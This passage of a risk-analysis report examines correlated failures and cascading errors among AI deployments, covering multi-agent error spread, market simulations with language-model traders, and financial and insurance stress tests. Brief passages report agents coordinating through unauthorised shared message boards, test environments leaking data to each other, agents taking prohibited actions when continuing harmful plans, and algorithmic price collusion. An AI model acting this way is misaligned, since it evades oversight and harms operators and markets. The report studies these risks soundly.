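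The ability to switch each deployment to another model helps most against outages. In the table at the start of this section, five hospitals used each model and had no alternative, so at least five failed in 1 year in 100. If all ten could switch to the other model when their own broke down, model faults would stop them only if both models were faulty, and the chance of that is 1 in 40,000. But if a hospital needs both models to work, for example because one has to approve the other's output, a fault in either will stop it. The chance that all ten hospitals stop is then 1 in 100, even with the same two contracts.

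Switching only works if somebody notices the fault. When a wrong answer looks plausible, that is unlikely unless the other model disagrees, so the measured correlations matter. Suppose a fifth of each model's 0.5 per cent fault risk comes from something they share, such as the same outdated medical articles. The chance that all ten hospitals fail is then about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 40,000 if the models' faults were independent, so even this modest overlap removes most of the protection expected from a second vendor.

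Three providers also dominate the market, as Trout and colleagues report, so most organisations that want leading models cannot use the five or ten separate models shown in some rows of the table. A doctor, or a simple program that rejects any dose above a fixed limit, may be a more independent check than a fourth language model.

A hospital can measure the joint error rate directly, without a copula, by comparing two models' mistakes on its own past cases, as suggested earlier. This works well for common mistakes, because 300 cases without a joint error are good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a joint error, and it would have to repeat the test whenever either provider changed its model.

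## Simulating cascades and feedback between AI systems

Deployments can also fail together because they affect one another, even if their models share no faults. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept reacting to each other in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Suppose, hypothetically, that bot A always charged 25 per cent more than bot B, and B always charged 1 per cent less than A. Each round would multiply the price by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24, and a $50 book would pass $24 million after 62 rounds.

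### Why trees and ordinary Bayesian networks cannot represent loops

Fault trees and event trees run in one direction between causes and consequences and never return to an earlier event. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop either, because the computer calculates each variable's probabilities from the variables that point to it. If A's price depends on B's and B's depends on A's, the computer can't calculate either one first.

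Attackers and defenders who adapt to each other form a feedback loop, as do trading agents that react to prices they have moved.

The usual way around the restriction is to use separate variables for each period. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of AI agents by treating each agent's turn as a separate point, which converts a feedback loop with a fixed number of rounds into a chain. This works well for short loops, but ten variables tracked weekly for a year become 520. If attackers keep changing tactics, probabilities estimated in March will also be wrong by September. Jackson and colleagues warn that building such dynamics into a model adds many parameters and much uncertainty.

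Three other methods handle loops more naturally:

| Method | Inputs | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread on a network | Who passes output to whom, how often recipients adopt an error, how fast they drop it | How far one error travels | Reduces behaviour to a few fixed probabilities |
| Agent-based model | Simulated actors, their rules and their surroundings | Many possible histories | Depends on rules that are hard to check |
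| System dynamics | Quantities that build up, and the rates at which they change | The course of the totals over time | Ignores differences between individuals |

### Spread on a network

The analyst starts from a map of which agents use one another's output, estimates how often a recipient adopts an error, and follows the error from one round to the next. Suppose each faulty agent passes its output to 20 others, and each of these adopts the error with a probability of 4 per cent. One fault then leads on average to 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 further faults. Those lead to 0.64 more, and so on:

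1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

| Chance of adoption | Further faults per fault | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4.5% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 4.75% | 0.95 | 20 |
| 5% or more | 1 or more | No limit, unless something stops the spread |

If each agent has 20 recipients, raising the rate at which they adopt errors from 4 to 4.75 per cent quadruples the total number of errors. A new model version that accepts other agents' outputs slightly more often could cause this rise, and a tester would probably not notice. In 1,000 trials, agents would adopt about 40 errors at the lower rate and 48 at the higher one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding connections also increases the spread. If the adoption rate stays at 4 per cent but each agent has 25 recipients, each error leads to one more on average, and the spread no longer dies out by itself.

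Outbreak sizes vary widely around the averages. At 4.75 per cent, 38 per cent of faults do not spread at all, and a few very large outbreaks raise the average to 20. Chance still matters above the threshold. At 6 per cent, about two-thirds of faults die out and the rest keep spreading.

Agents use their connections to check one another, so removing connections to contain errors can also make agents less reliable. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) calculates this trade-off for 32 agents that are each right 65 per cent of the time. For a majority vote among an agent and its neighbours to be right 90 per cent of the time, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. If an error has a 4 per cent chance of crossing each link, each agent can have up to 24 neighbours before errors start to multiply. At 8 per cent the limit is 12, so no network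 meets both requirements. The vote calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for agents that run on similar models.

### Assumptions that fail in real networks

In the example, every agent has the same number of contacts. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two popular frameworks in which a supervisor agent directs several workers. An error planted in the supervisor reached every agent in both frameworks, while an error planted in a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of agents in one and 15.9 per cent in the other.

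For uneven networks, Xie and colleagues follow each agent separately. If sᵢ is the probability that agent *i* currently holds the error, its value in the next round is:

sᵢ(next) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − β × sⱼ)]

Here β is the chance that one agent convinces another in a round, δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a round, and the product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. If every agent has 20 contacts, each fault causes roughly 20 × β / δ further faults. With β = 0.04 and agents that drop the error after one round (δ = 1), the result is again 0.8. If agents keep the error for ten rounds on average (δ = 0.1), it rises to 8. The speed of correction can therefore matter more than the adoption rate. When Xie and colleagues fitted this equation to observed workflows, δ was never above 0.025, so the agents hardly ever corrected themselves.

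The example also assumes that every message reaches somebody new. In a small network, agents soon send the error to others who already have it, which blurs the threshold. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of them passed on the error. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6 per cent of runs when each fault led to 0.64 further faults and in 19.6 per cent when it led to 1.2, with no sudden jump at 1.

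Assuming that agents respond independently is more dangerous. Suppose all the agents run on one model and react to each error in the same way. An average adoption rate of 4 per cent could then mean that every agent adopts one error in 25 and none adopts the rest. Tests would still show an average of 0.8 further faults per fault, but that one error would spread through the whole network.

Finally, the map of connections between AI systems may be incomplete. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that two supposedly separate test environments in public software for testing AI agents could exchange data through a default network setting. Agents in separate test runs at OpenAI have reportedly coordinated through unauthorised shared message boards.

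### Agent-based models

In an agent-based model, the analyst writes rules for many simulated actors and has a computer play out what happens. To study fraud, an analyst might:

1. create 200 criminals and 1,000 companies with different budgets
2. have each criminal copy last month's most profitable attack, and each company buy the filter that worked best for similar companies
3. let everyone act, record the losses, and use the new situation as the starting point for the next month
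4. repeat the whole simulation many times with different random numbers
5. compare the results with real loss records, then change one rule and start again

The simulation needs no separate mechanism for the feedback between attack and defence, because each month's results are the next month's inputs. Each run produces one possible history. Losses might fall steadily in some runs, and rise and fall in others as attackers and defenders catch up with each other.

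Real criminals may follow quite different rules, and several sets of rules can reproduce the same loss records. Researchers can now replace the written rules with language models that decide for each actor. This is more realistic if the real actors are AI agents, but it is expensive and makes the actors' choices harder to explain. Hammond and colleagues say the basic difficulty is making a simulation faithful enough to predict anything yet simple enough to analyse. They suggest training small models to imitate larger ones in a narrow field, because simulating large populations of the most advanced agents would cost too much.

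### System dynamics

System dynamics models track totals rather than individual actors. The analyst chooses the quantities that build up (stocks), the rates at which they rise and fall (flows), and how a stock affects its own flows (feedback). Niu and colleagues' model of how an error spreads has a similar structure, in which agents move between four groups: those that have not encountered the error, those that have received it, those that pass it on, and those that have rejected it.

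Suppose a public agency's AI makes 40 wrong decisions a week. It also reads old decisions, so every ten uncorrected mistakes lead to one more each week. Staff correct 30 per cent of the uncorrected mistakes each week, but can never manage more than 100. If E is the number of uncorrected mistakes, then:

weekly change in E = 40 + 0.1 × E − (0.3 × E or 100, whichever is smaller)

The backlog settles at 200 mistakes, where 60 new ones arrive and staff correct 60 each week. If a faulty update adds 300 mistakes in one day and the provider repairs it that evening, the backlog jumps to 500 and returns to about 200 within half a year. If the same one-day fault adds 500 mistakes instead, the backlog jumps to 700. New mistakes then arrive faster than staff can correct them, and after half a year the backlog has grown to almost 1,800.

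The tipping point is a backlog of 600. The agency could use this to decide how many extra staff it should have available after a bad update. But the tipping point depends heavily on the strength of the feedback, which is often a guess. If every 20 uncorrected mistakes led to one more, instead of every ten, the tipping point would be 1,200. The model also assumes that every mistake is equally likely to cause new ones, whereas in practice mistakes in a few widely read records might cause most of them.

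### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Errors are one of several things that can go wrong between agents. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure, based on the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When the two met on a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

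*Conflict* arises when agents with different goals reach a worse result than one they could have agreed on. In GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54 per cent of cases.

*Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 per cent in local markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. This evidence comes from real prices, so it does not depend on how accurate a simulation is.

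An analyst needs to know which failure to expect before choosing a safeguard. Better communication helps agents that share a goal, but could make it easier for competing sellers to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models improve, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse.

### Experiments with markets

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset, whose true value started at 100, rose to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models and the rest bought and sold at random. The researchers varied the share of traders that were language models from zero to 100 per cent. Within each market, all the language-model traders ran on the same model, a version of Claude or Gemini.

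When traders had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language models rose. When every trader was a language model, the average gap between the price and the true value was only 1.3 to 2.1. The researchers then gave every trader the same misleading commentary each round, which said that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With this commentary, each increase in the share of language models made the price less accurate. The gap was five to seven times as large when every trader was a language model as when every trader was random. Only 42 to 68 per cent of the models' orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with all of them under neutral commentary.

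Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied a market with stronger feedback. They rebuilt a 2008 experiment with human participants, in which six forecasters predict a price over 50 periods and their predictions determine the price:

price = (average prediction + 3) / 1.05

The asset pays 3 per period and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so its true value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. If all six forecasters predict 60, the price is 60. If they all predict 100, the price is 98, which seems to confirm that they were nearly right.

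Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models. In some groups of six identical agents, the price settled at the true value, while other groups produced bubbles like those of the human participants. Groups that mixed models were unpredictable. The same set-up could lead to a stable price in one run and repeated bubbles in the next, with no outside shock. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents used models that had produced them in identical groups. Advanced models that had stayed at the true value in identical groups began to follow trends when others did, which could increase their profits and make the price more volatile. Testing such a model only with copies of itself would therefore have suggested that it stabilises prices.

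Other studies disagree on how AI traders compare with people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* reports that auction markets with language models approached the efficient price less well than markets with humans, and that model families differed greatly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. That result may be compatible with the findings of Ross and colleagues, whose traders all read the same commentary.

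### Experiments with workflows

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of Grok 4.3. They gave one agent a false answer and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it in 36 invented tasks. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted the error when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. This was a third of the neighbours in each case, so the error spread further only because more agents received it. In 12 of the tasks, the researchers followed the error until it stopped spreading. It reached 20 per cent of the other agents in the two-neighbour network and 33 per cent in both the four- and five-neighbour networks.

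Yu and colleagues inserted false facts into six kinds of question-answering workflow, using three Qwen models. When every agent that read the original task received the false fact, the share of correct final answers fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points. When only one agent received it and it had to spread from there, the fall was about 2 to 4 points. Xie and colleagues instead counted the agents that relied on an outdated notice planted in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks they tested, the notice eventually reached every agent. This is compatible with the small fall in Yu and colleagues' single-agent case, because a team can repeat a false fact and still answer correctly.

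An agent's record on its own tasks may be a poor predictor of how easily it adopts a bad plan. Wu and colleagues ran 20 scenarios with four set-ups. The agents took prohibited actions in at most 5 per cent of cases on normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent when given a half-finished harmful plan to continue. An analyst who used the first figure as the adoption rate in a model of how such plans spread would greatly underestimate the risk. However, the experiment covers only a single step and does not show that such a plan would keep spreading without help.

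### Do simulations predict real deployments?

The wording of the prompts strongly influenced several of these results. Ross and colleagues gave the traders misleading commentary that included an instruction to use the lower value. Niu and colleagues gave each agent reliability scores for its own source and its neighbours' reports, and the agents followed whichever was rated more reliable in all 420 decisions. They describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how often agents spread errors spontaneously. Xie and colleagues placed their notice in an agent's instructions, which gave it more authority than a passing mistake by another agent. The measured adoption rates could therefore be much higher than the rates for everyday errors.

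Results can also change with the model. According to Saxena and colleagues, several earlier studies found that language models produced fewer bubbles than people, which suggested they would calm markets. Testing a wider range of models, and groups that mixed them, led to a different conclusion. A company that relies on such a result should repeat the experiment when it changes models, because even a small rise in the adoption rate can push a network past its threshold.

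Neither market simulation included an exchange that could suspend trading or a supervisor who could switch off an agent. People would probably stop many real cascades early, so the simulations probably overstate the danger. But people take time to intervene. In one of Xie and colleagues' workflows, the error had affected an average of one round of work when a correction came at step two, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step six. Ahmed and colleagues warn that people who oversee many agents may also become overloaded and accept fluent but wrong conclusions. An analyst should therefore model the staff as well, including how much they can check in a day.

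Defenders of these simulations reply that they are meant to reveal mechanisms, not to estimate frequencies. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of language models in finance, calls agent-based simulation a tool for generating hypotheses. This defence is reasonable, since Ross and colleagues' experiment gives regulators a reason to find out how many AI traders read the same news service, even though it cannot show how often those traders will crash a market. But a mechanism that works in a simulation may be too weak to matter outside it, and only real data can settle that. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents.

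Some evidence suggests that simulations can predict outcomes to a limited extent, as well as reveal mechanisms. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent in a workflow responded to errors and combined the measurements to predict how strongly errors would affect the final output. Their predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual ranks, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored intermediate steps. The predictions were much less accurate about the size of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, barely better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26.

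Analysts can rely on simulations more for comparing two designs than for calculating expected losses. For example, a company could plant harmless false facts in a copy of its workflow, count how many agents adopt them, and see whether checking the supervisor's output stops more of them than checking each worker's. To estimate losses, it would also need its own incident records showing how often such errors arise and how long its staff take to notice them.

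## Stress tests in finance and insurance

To calculate the risk of joint failure, analysts need the probability of a shared fault, and to simulate cascades, they need to know how readily errors spread. For AI, they mostly have to guess both. A stress test keeps the scenario and consequence from Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk but leaves out the likelihood. An authority, usually a central bank or financial regulator, assumes that a specified severe event has happened and works out how it would affect a set of organisations.

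Stress testing suits shared AI models quite well. A bank can work out which of its services would stop if a leading model provider failed for three days, even though nobody has the records to estimate how often that will happen.

### How a system-wide test works

1. The authority describes the event in enough detail that every firm answers the same question: which service stops, for how long, and what keeps running.
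2. Each firm reports its losses and its responses, such as who would take over the work and which assets it would sell.
3. The authority adds up the losses and compares the responses. It looks for plans that can't all work at once and for plans that would harm other firms.
4. If the responses make the event worse, the authority sends the firms the new conditions and asks again.

The event has to be "severe but plausible", in the usual phrase. The authority has to judge which events qualify, but it doesn't have to defend a probability such as 1 in 200.

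The Bank of England calls its version a system-wide exploratory scenario. The current one covers private markets, where companies raise money outside public exchanges. It is only the second time Britain has tested the system as a whole rather than banks and insurers one by one, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) explains that the exercise examines how banks and other financial institutions respond to a shock. These responses matter because an action that protects one firm can hurt another.

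### What appears only in the total

Suppose five banks use the same provider's model to check payments for fraud. The authority asks what they would do if the provider failed for a day. Each bank replies that it would hold back its payments to other banks until staff had checked them by hand, but would still pay out £450 million in wages and withdrawals because customers can't wait. Each bank starts the day with £200 million in cash and expects to receive £500 million from the other banks.

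| £ million, for each bank | If only this bank holds back payments | If all five do |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 200 | 200 |
| Received from other banks | 500 | 0 |
| Paid to customers | 450 | 450 |
| Cash at the end | 250 | –250 |

Each bank expects to end the day with more cash than it started with, but would be £250 million short because the other banks are holding back the payments it is waiting for. No bank could have found this problem in its own records, because it comes from assuming that the other banks would carry on as normal.

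The authority might also find from the same returns that several banks are relying on the same checkers. If three of the banks each plan to hire 200 checkers from an agency that has only 300, the agency can supply only half of the checkers they need.

In the next round, the authority tells the banks that no payments will arrive. Each replies that it would sell £250 million of government bonds, for a total of £1.25 billion. If every £500 million of sales lowers the price by 1 per cent, the price falls by 2.5 per cent, and a pension fund that holds £10 billion of these bonds loses £250 million on paper, even if it does not use AI. The authority has found that a common-cause failure at five banks can become a cascade that spreads through bond prices.

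The result depends on the accuracy of firms' answers, and firms have an interest in overstating how good their backup plans are. It also depends on the authority's own estimate of how sales affect the price. A stress test cannot show whether the event is likely enough to justify an expensive safeguard.

### How far the authorities have got with AI

Three authorities warned in 2026 about financial firms' dependence on a few technology suppliers: the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. None of them has reported a stress test in which a shared AI model fails.

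| | Measured | Judged possible | Test of a shared AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | How many companies use AI; how many cyber incidents at banks start with suppliers | Trouble at one supplier affects many banks | None reported |
| Bank of England | Who supplies firms' most important AI systems; how much freedom AI agents have | Agents react alike and amplify market stress | An option for the next system-wide exercise |
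| FSB | No figures in its warning | AI changes cyber risk enough to undermine confidence in markets | None reported |

The ECB's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), published on 18 November, warns that institutions can share a risk through the same AI technology even if they use it for different tasks. The paper draws on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and other research, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). About 20 per cent of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up roughly 6.5 percentage points from 2024. A new indicator suggests that a sizeable share of companies, mostly in information technology and finance, are exposed to AI-related opportunities and risks.

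These figures describe how widely companies use AI or could be affected by it. They don't show how many banks would have to stop work if one provider failed, so the warning about shared providers is based on judgement. Weistroffer also cautions that the surveys aren't directly comparable, because their questions and respondents differ. The paper calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers, both of which would help with a stress test.

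A companion EconoTimes article, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026), reports that around one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside company. Most major incidents had limited effects, and none has become systemic in the euro area's banking system. But that figure doesn't show how many banks each incident hit, so the ECB's view that an incident at a major supplier could affect large parts of the banking system is still a judgement, though a reasonable one when banks buy so much from so few companies.

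Concentration may also have an advantage. The ECB points out that large suppliers may have privileged access to the most advanced AI models and enough expertise to use them to defend their customers. A bank that moved to a small supplier to spread its risk could end up with weaker protection.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February, citing unnamed people, that the ECB and other authorities had asked banks what they would do if a cloud provider or data centre became unavailable at short notice. The answers would be a useful start, but someone would have to combine them to reveal the problem in the five-bank example.

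Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specifically for AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April 2026 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejects the committee's charge that the Bank is waiting to see what happens, and agrees that stress tests are valuable. She doesn't announce one for AI, but describes work that could lead to one. The Bank is analysing a range of possible outcomes from AI investment and adoption, and wants to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. A joint group of authorities and firms has also published two scenarios for firms to test themselves against, both involving attackers who use new AI technologies.

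By October, turmoil caused by AI was among the options for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, according to an unnamed source quoted by Claims Journal. A second source said nobody had made a decision, and a third said there were alternatives. The current exercise already includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but a bank with no AI shares or loans to AI companies could come through that fall well and still be unable to process payments if its model provider failed.

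The Bank has data on who depends on whom from its 2026 survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provide 53 per cent of the AI systems that matter most to firms. Three suppliers account for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

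About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and they described their own systems. The 79 per cent figure also counts relationships without weighting them by importance, so a firm that uses a cloud company to draft newsletters adds as much to it as one that couldn't make payments without that company. To estimate losses, an authority would also have to ask which operations would stop if the provider failed, and how soon.

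Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the survey also found 80 per cent of firms using AI agents to support decisions that people still made, but only 2 per cent giving them broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, therefore considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far. It is concerned that agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments quickly, leaving firms and regulators less time to react, even if every agent does what its owner intended.

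The Bank is studying this with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, in Project Logos. The project simulates markets where AI agents manage portfolios. Like the market experiments described earlier, it can show how herding might start. Its findings could help the Bank choose an event for a stress test, but it does not replace one, because a stress test would use real firms' holdings and plans.

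The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 mentions recent incidents that showed how hard AI agents are to control, individually and in groups. It concludes that shared technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected.

Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026. The summary of *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warns that frontier AI may change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across markets. Bailey was especially concerned about "highly concentrated third-party service providers", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

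In the accompanying press release, the FSB (2026) asks financial firms to ensure that they can recover from an incident and that their critical suppliers are resilient. The FSB says it is also considering what steps it can take itself. The warning deserves attention because Bailey sees what many national authorities report, but it doesn't include an estimate of the size of potential losses.

### How insurers set an accumulation scenario

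Insurers run a similar exercise to check whether they could bear their accumulation risk. They define an event, count the policies it would affect, estimate the share of income each customer would lose, and compare the total payout with their capital.

The wording of the policies matters as much as the event. Insurance against business interruption typically starts to pay only after a waiting period of several hours, and never pays more than a fixed limit. For one customer:

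payout = income per day × share lost × (days of outage − waiting period), up to the limit

Suppose an insurer has sold 10,000 policies that cover outages at a customer's suppliers. It defines the event as a failure of all of one provider's models for three days, with no loss of data and no damage to the cloud. According to its records, 3,000 customers depend on this provider. The waiting period is half a day, so the insurer pays for 2.5 days, up to $2 million per customer.

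| Customers | Number | Income per day | Share lost | Payout each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,400 | $20,000 | 10% | $5,000 | $12 million |
| Medium | 500 | $200,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $50 million |
| Large | 100 | $3 million | 30% | $2 million (limit) | $200 million |
| **All** | **3,000** | | | | **$262 million** |

Without the limit, each large customer would receive $2.25 million. If the insurer has $300 million available for a single event, it passes its own test. The margin is thin, though, and it depends on guesses:

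| Change to the scenario | Total payout |
|---|---|
| None | $262 million |
| The outage lasts half a day | $0 |
| Backup models are overloaded, so customers lose twice the share of income | $324 million |
| The outage lasts six days | $336 million |
| 4,500 customers depend on the provider, in the same proportions | $393 million |

Doubling the length of the outage adds less than a third to the bill because the large customers have already reached their limit. The limit doesn't stop the total from rising with the number of customers affected. That number is also the hardest for the insurer to check, since many customers use the provider only through another company's software.

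The half-day outage would cost the insurer nothing, but its customers would still lose income. A government estimating the damage to the economy would also have to count losses within the waiting period, losses above the policy limits, and the losses of uninsured companies.

Insurers also buy insurance from reinsurers, which can create the same problem as in the example of the five banks. Suppose ten insurers like this one all rely on the same reinsurer to cover their losses above $200 million. Each would pass on $62 million and regard itself as safe. The reinsurer would owe $620 million, and if it had only $500 million, it could not pay all of them in full. A regulator who collected all ten scenarios could see this in advance if the insurers had used the same event.

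### A published scenario for the cloud

In 2018, Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, published a scenario of this type with AIR Worldwide, a catastrophe modelling company. *Cloud Down* assumed that one of the three largest cloud providers in the United States went offline for three to six days. Its central estimates were that American businesses would lose between $6.9 billion and $14.7 billion in total, and that insurers would pay between $1.5 billion and $2.8 billion of this. Businesses would bear the rest, about four-fifths of the loss.

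Both organisations had a commercial interest in the subject. Insurers at Lloyd's sell cyber policies, AIR sold its models to insurers, and a large uninsured loss gives customers a good reason to buy more cover. This is a reason to check who chose the outage length and the share of income lost, though not to dismiss the estimate.

The 2018 figures are also too old to use for AI, because hardly any company then had work that would stop without a language model. A cloud outage can also take down websites, databases and payment systems, whereas many companies could keep working without their AI model, only more slowly. An analyst can reuse the scenario's structure but needs new data on how much work each company would lose.

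### What the returns leave out

A firm can report only the dependencies it knows about. In the British survey, 24 per cent of firms said they had an in-depth understanding of the AI systems they bought, and 81 per cent relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to 凤凰网. Suppose one of the five banks buys its fraud checks from a software company and doesn't know which model they run on. It would report no losses from the outage and promise to make its payments as usual. The authority would then count on £500 million a day in payments that might not arrive.

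An authority can overcome this problem by asking the suppliers. Britain's regime for critical third parties gives regulators direct oversight of companies whose failure could affect many financial firms. But the regime covers only companies that the government has designated, and there were none when Breeden wrote in April 2026. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of the year.

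Even a firm that knows its supplier may have no good alternative to report. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* cites minutes in which a group convened by the Bank of England attributes the concentration to the nature of the business, because the leading models and the computing power behind them can have few substitutes. If every bank plans to switch to the same second provider, the authority should ask that provider how many new customers it could take on in an hour.

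The choice of event also affects the result. A bank that has prepared for an outage has staff ready to take over when the model stops working. If a faulty update instead makes the model approve fraudulent payments, the model keeps running and nobody calls in the staff. The insurer's scenario also omits this kind of failure. A policy that pays only when a service stops would not cover losses from the faulty update, while claims for bad advice or wrongly refused loans might arrive years later under other policies.

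Regulators can reduce this problem with a reverse stress test, which works backward from the harm, as analysts do with incomplete scenarios. For example, a bank that can't survive two days without incoming payments might list everything that could stop those payments.

AI agents also make the second step of the test harder. Managers can say what they would do in a crisis, but they may not know what their agents would do. Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) warn that AI struggles with extreme events that nobody foresaw because it relies on past data. A firm that lets agents trade or move deposits should therefore run them on the scenario in a test environment and report what they did, instead of asking managers to predict it.

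The widest gap in coverage is outside finance. Financial regulators can require every bank to answer the same questions by the same date. No comparable authority collects such answers from hospitals, electricity companies and software firms together, although they may all use the same model. A test limited to banks has to assume that the power stays on and that the software company can repair its product, even if the electricity and software companies both depend on the AI provider that has just failed. Insurers have customers in all these industries, but each insurer sees only its own policies, and public hospitals might not buy insurance at all.

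Until an authority has the power to question organisations in every sector, regulators in different sectors could at least agree on one scenario, such as a three-day failure of a named provider. They could put it to the organisations they supervise in the same month and compare the backup plans.

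## Checking a risk model and using it in a decision

A stress test works without a probability, but a provider deciding whether to release a model needs a rough estimate of how likely the harm is, and someone should check that estimate before anyone relies on it. An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have never happened, and Jackson and colleagues add that even near-misses are poorly documented. The 22 experts at their workshop did not agree on a standard of proof, but they named several partial checks. An analyst can try these on the earlier ransomware example, in which 70 criminal groups using AI cause $44.3 million of harm a year.

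### Checks that need no catastrophe

An analyst who can't test a whole pathway can sometimes test one step of it. The example assumes that 15 per cent of the AI-written emails get the criminals in. Suppose researchers send such emails to 100 companies that have agreed to take part, and 28 of the attempts work. If the true rate were 15 per cent, a result that high would occur less than once in a thousand trials, so the assumption is almost certainly wrong for companies like these. Changing the rate to 28 per cent raises the estimated annual harm to $69 million.

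The analyst should make this comparison before adding the new figure to the model, because a model will match the data used to build it. Jackson and colleagues suggest uplift studies as a source of such tests. Analysts can also compare a model's estimates with past losses, as Murray and colleagues did with ransom payments, but sources differ so much on the amount of damage that a mismatch may come from the records rather than the model. A model that predicts common attacks well may also be wrong about rare ones.

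A sensitivity analysis shows how much each input affects the result. The analyst moves one input from the bottom to the top of its plausible range, holds the others at their best guesses and recalculates. The ranges here come from the earlier distributions. For the two probabilities, they leave out the most extreme tenth of the distribution.

| Input | Range | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per success | $0.8 million to $8 million | $16 million to $161 million |
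| Attempts per group | 3 to 12 | $22 million to $89 million |
| Criminal groups | 40 to 130 | $25 million to $82 million |
| Break-in by email | 7% to 33% | $29 million to $78 million |
| Locking the files | 25% to 58% | $28 million to $64 million |

If a regulator has set a limit of $100 million, the harm per success is the only input that can push the estimate over that limit by itself, which happens at about $5 million per success. The next month of research should therefore go into insurers' claims records rather than emails. However, moderate errors in several inputs can also push the estimate above $100 million if they all run in the same direction. The simulation described earlier covers those combinations.

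Workshop participants also proposed testing whether the ranking of causes stays stable when estimates change. In the ransomware example, the number of attempts accounted for 55 per cent of the increase due to AI, their success rate for 38 per cent and the harm per success for 7 per cent. If another expert thought each AI-assisted attack cost $4 million instead of $2.2 million, the shares would become 38, 26 and 36 per cent. The number of attempts would still rank first, but harm per success would move from last to second. A company could reasonably act on the finding that the number of attempts contributes most, but it should distrust the order of the other two causes. A stable ranking shows that the model is coherent, but the model could still be wrong.

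The workshop's most practical suggestion was a register of assumptions. Each entry gives the evidence for an assumption, the analyst's confidence in it and the news that would overturn it. For the ransomware model, part of the register might read:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Reason to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals try both email and software flaws | Police interviews | Medium | Reports of groups that use only one |
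| The provider's filters do not stop these groups | Tests by outside researchers | High | A new filter, or a new way around it |
| Companies take a month to repair a flaw | Survey from last year | Low | A tool that repairs flaws automatically |

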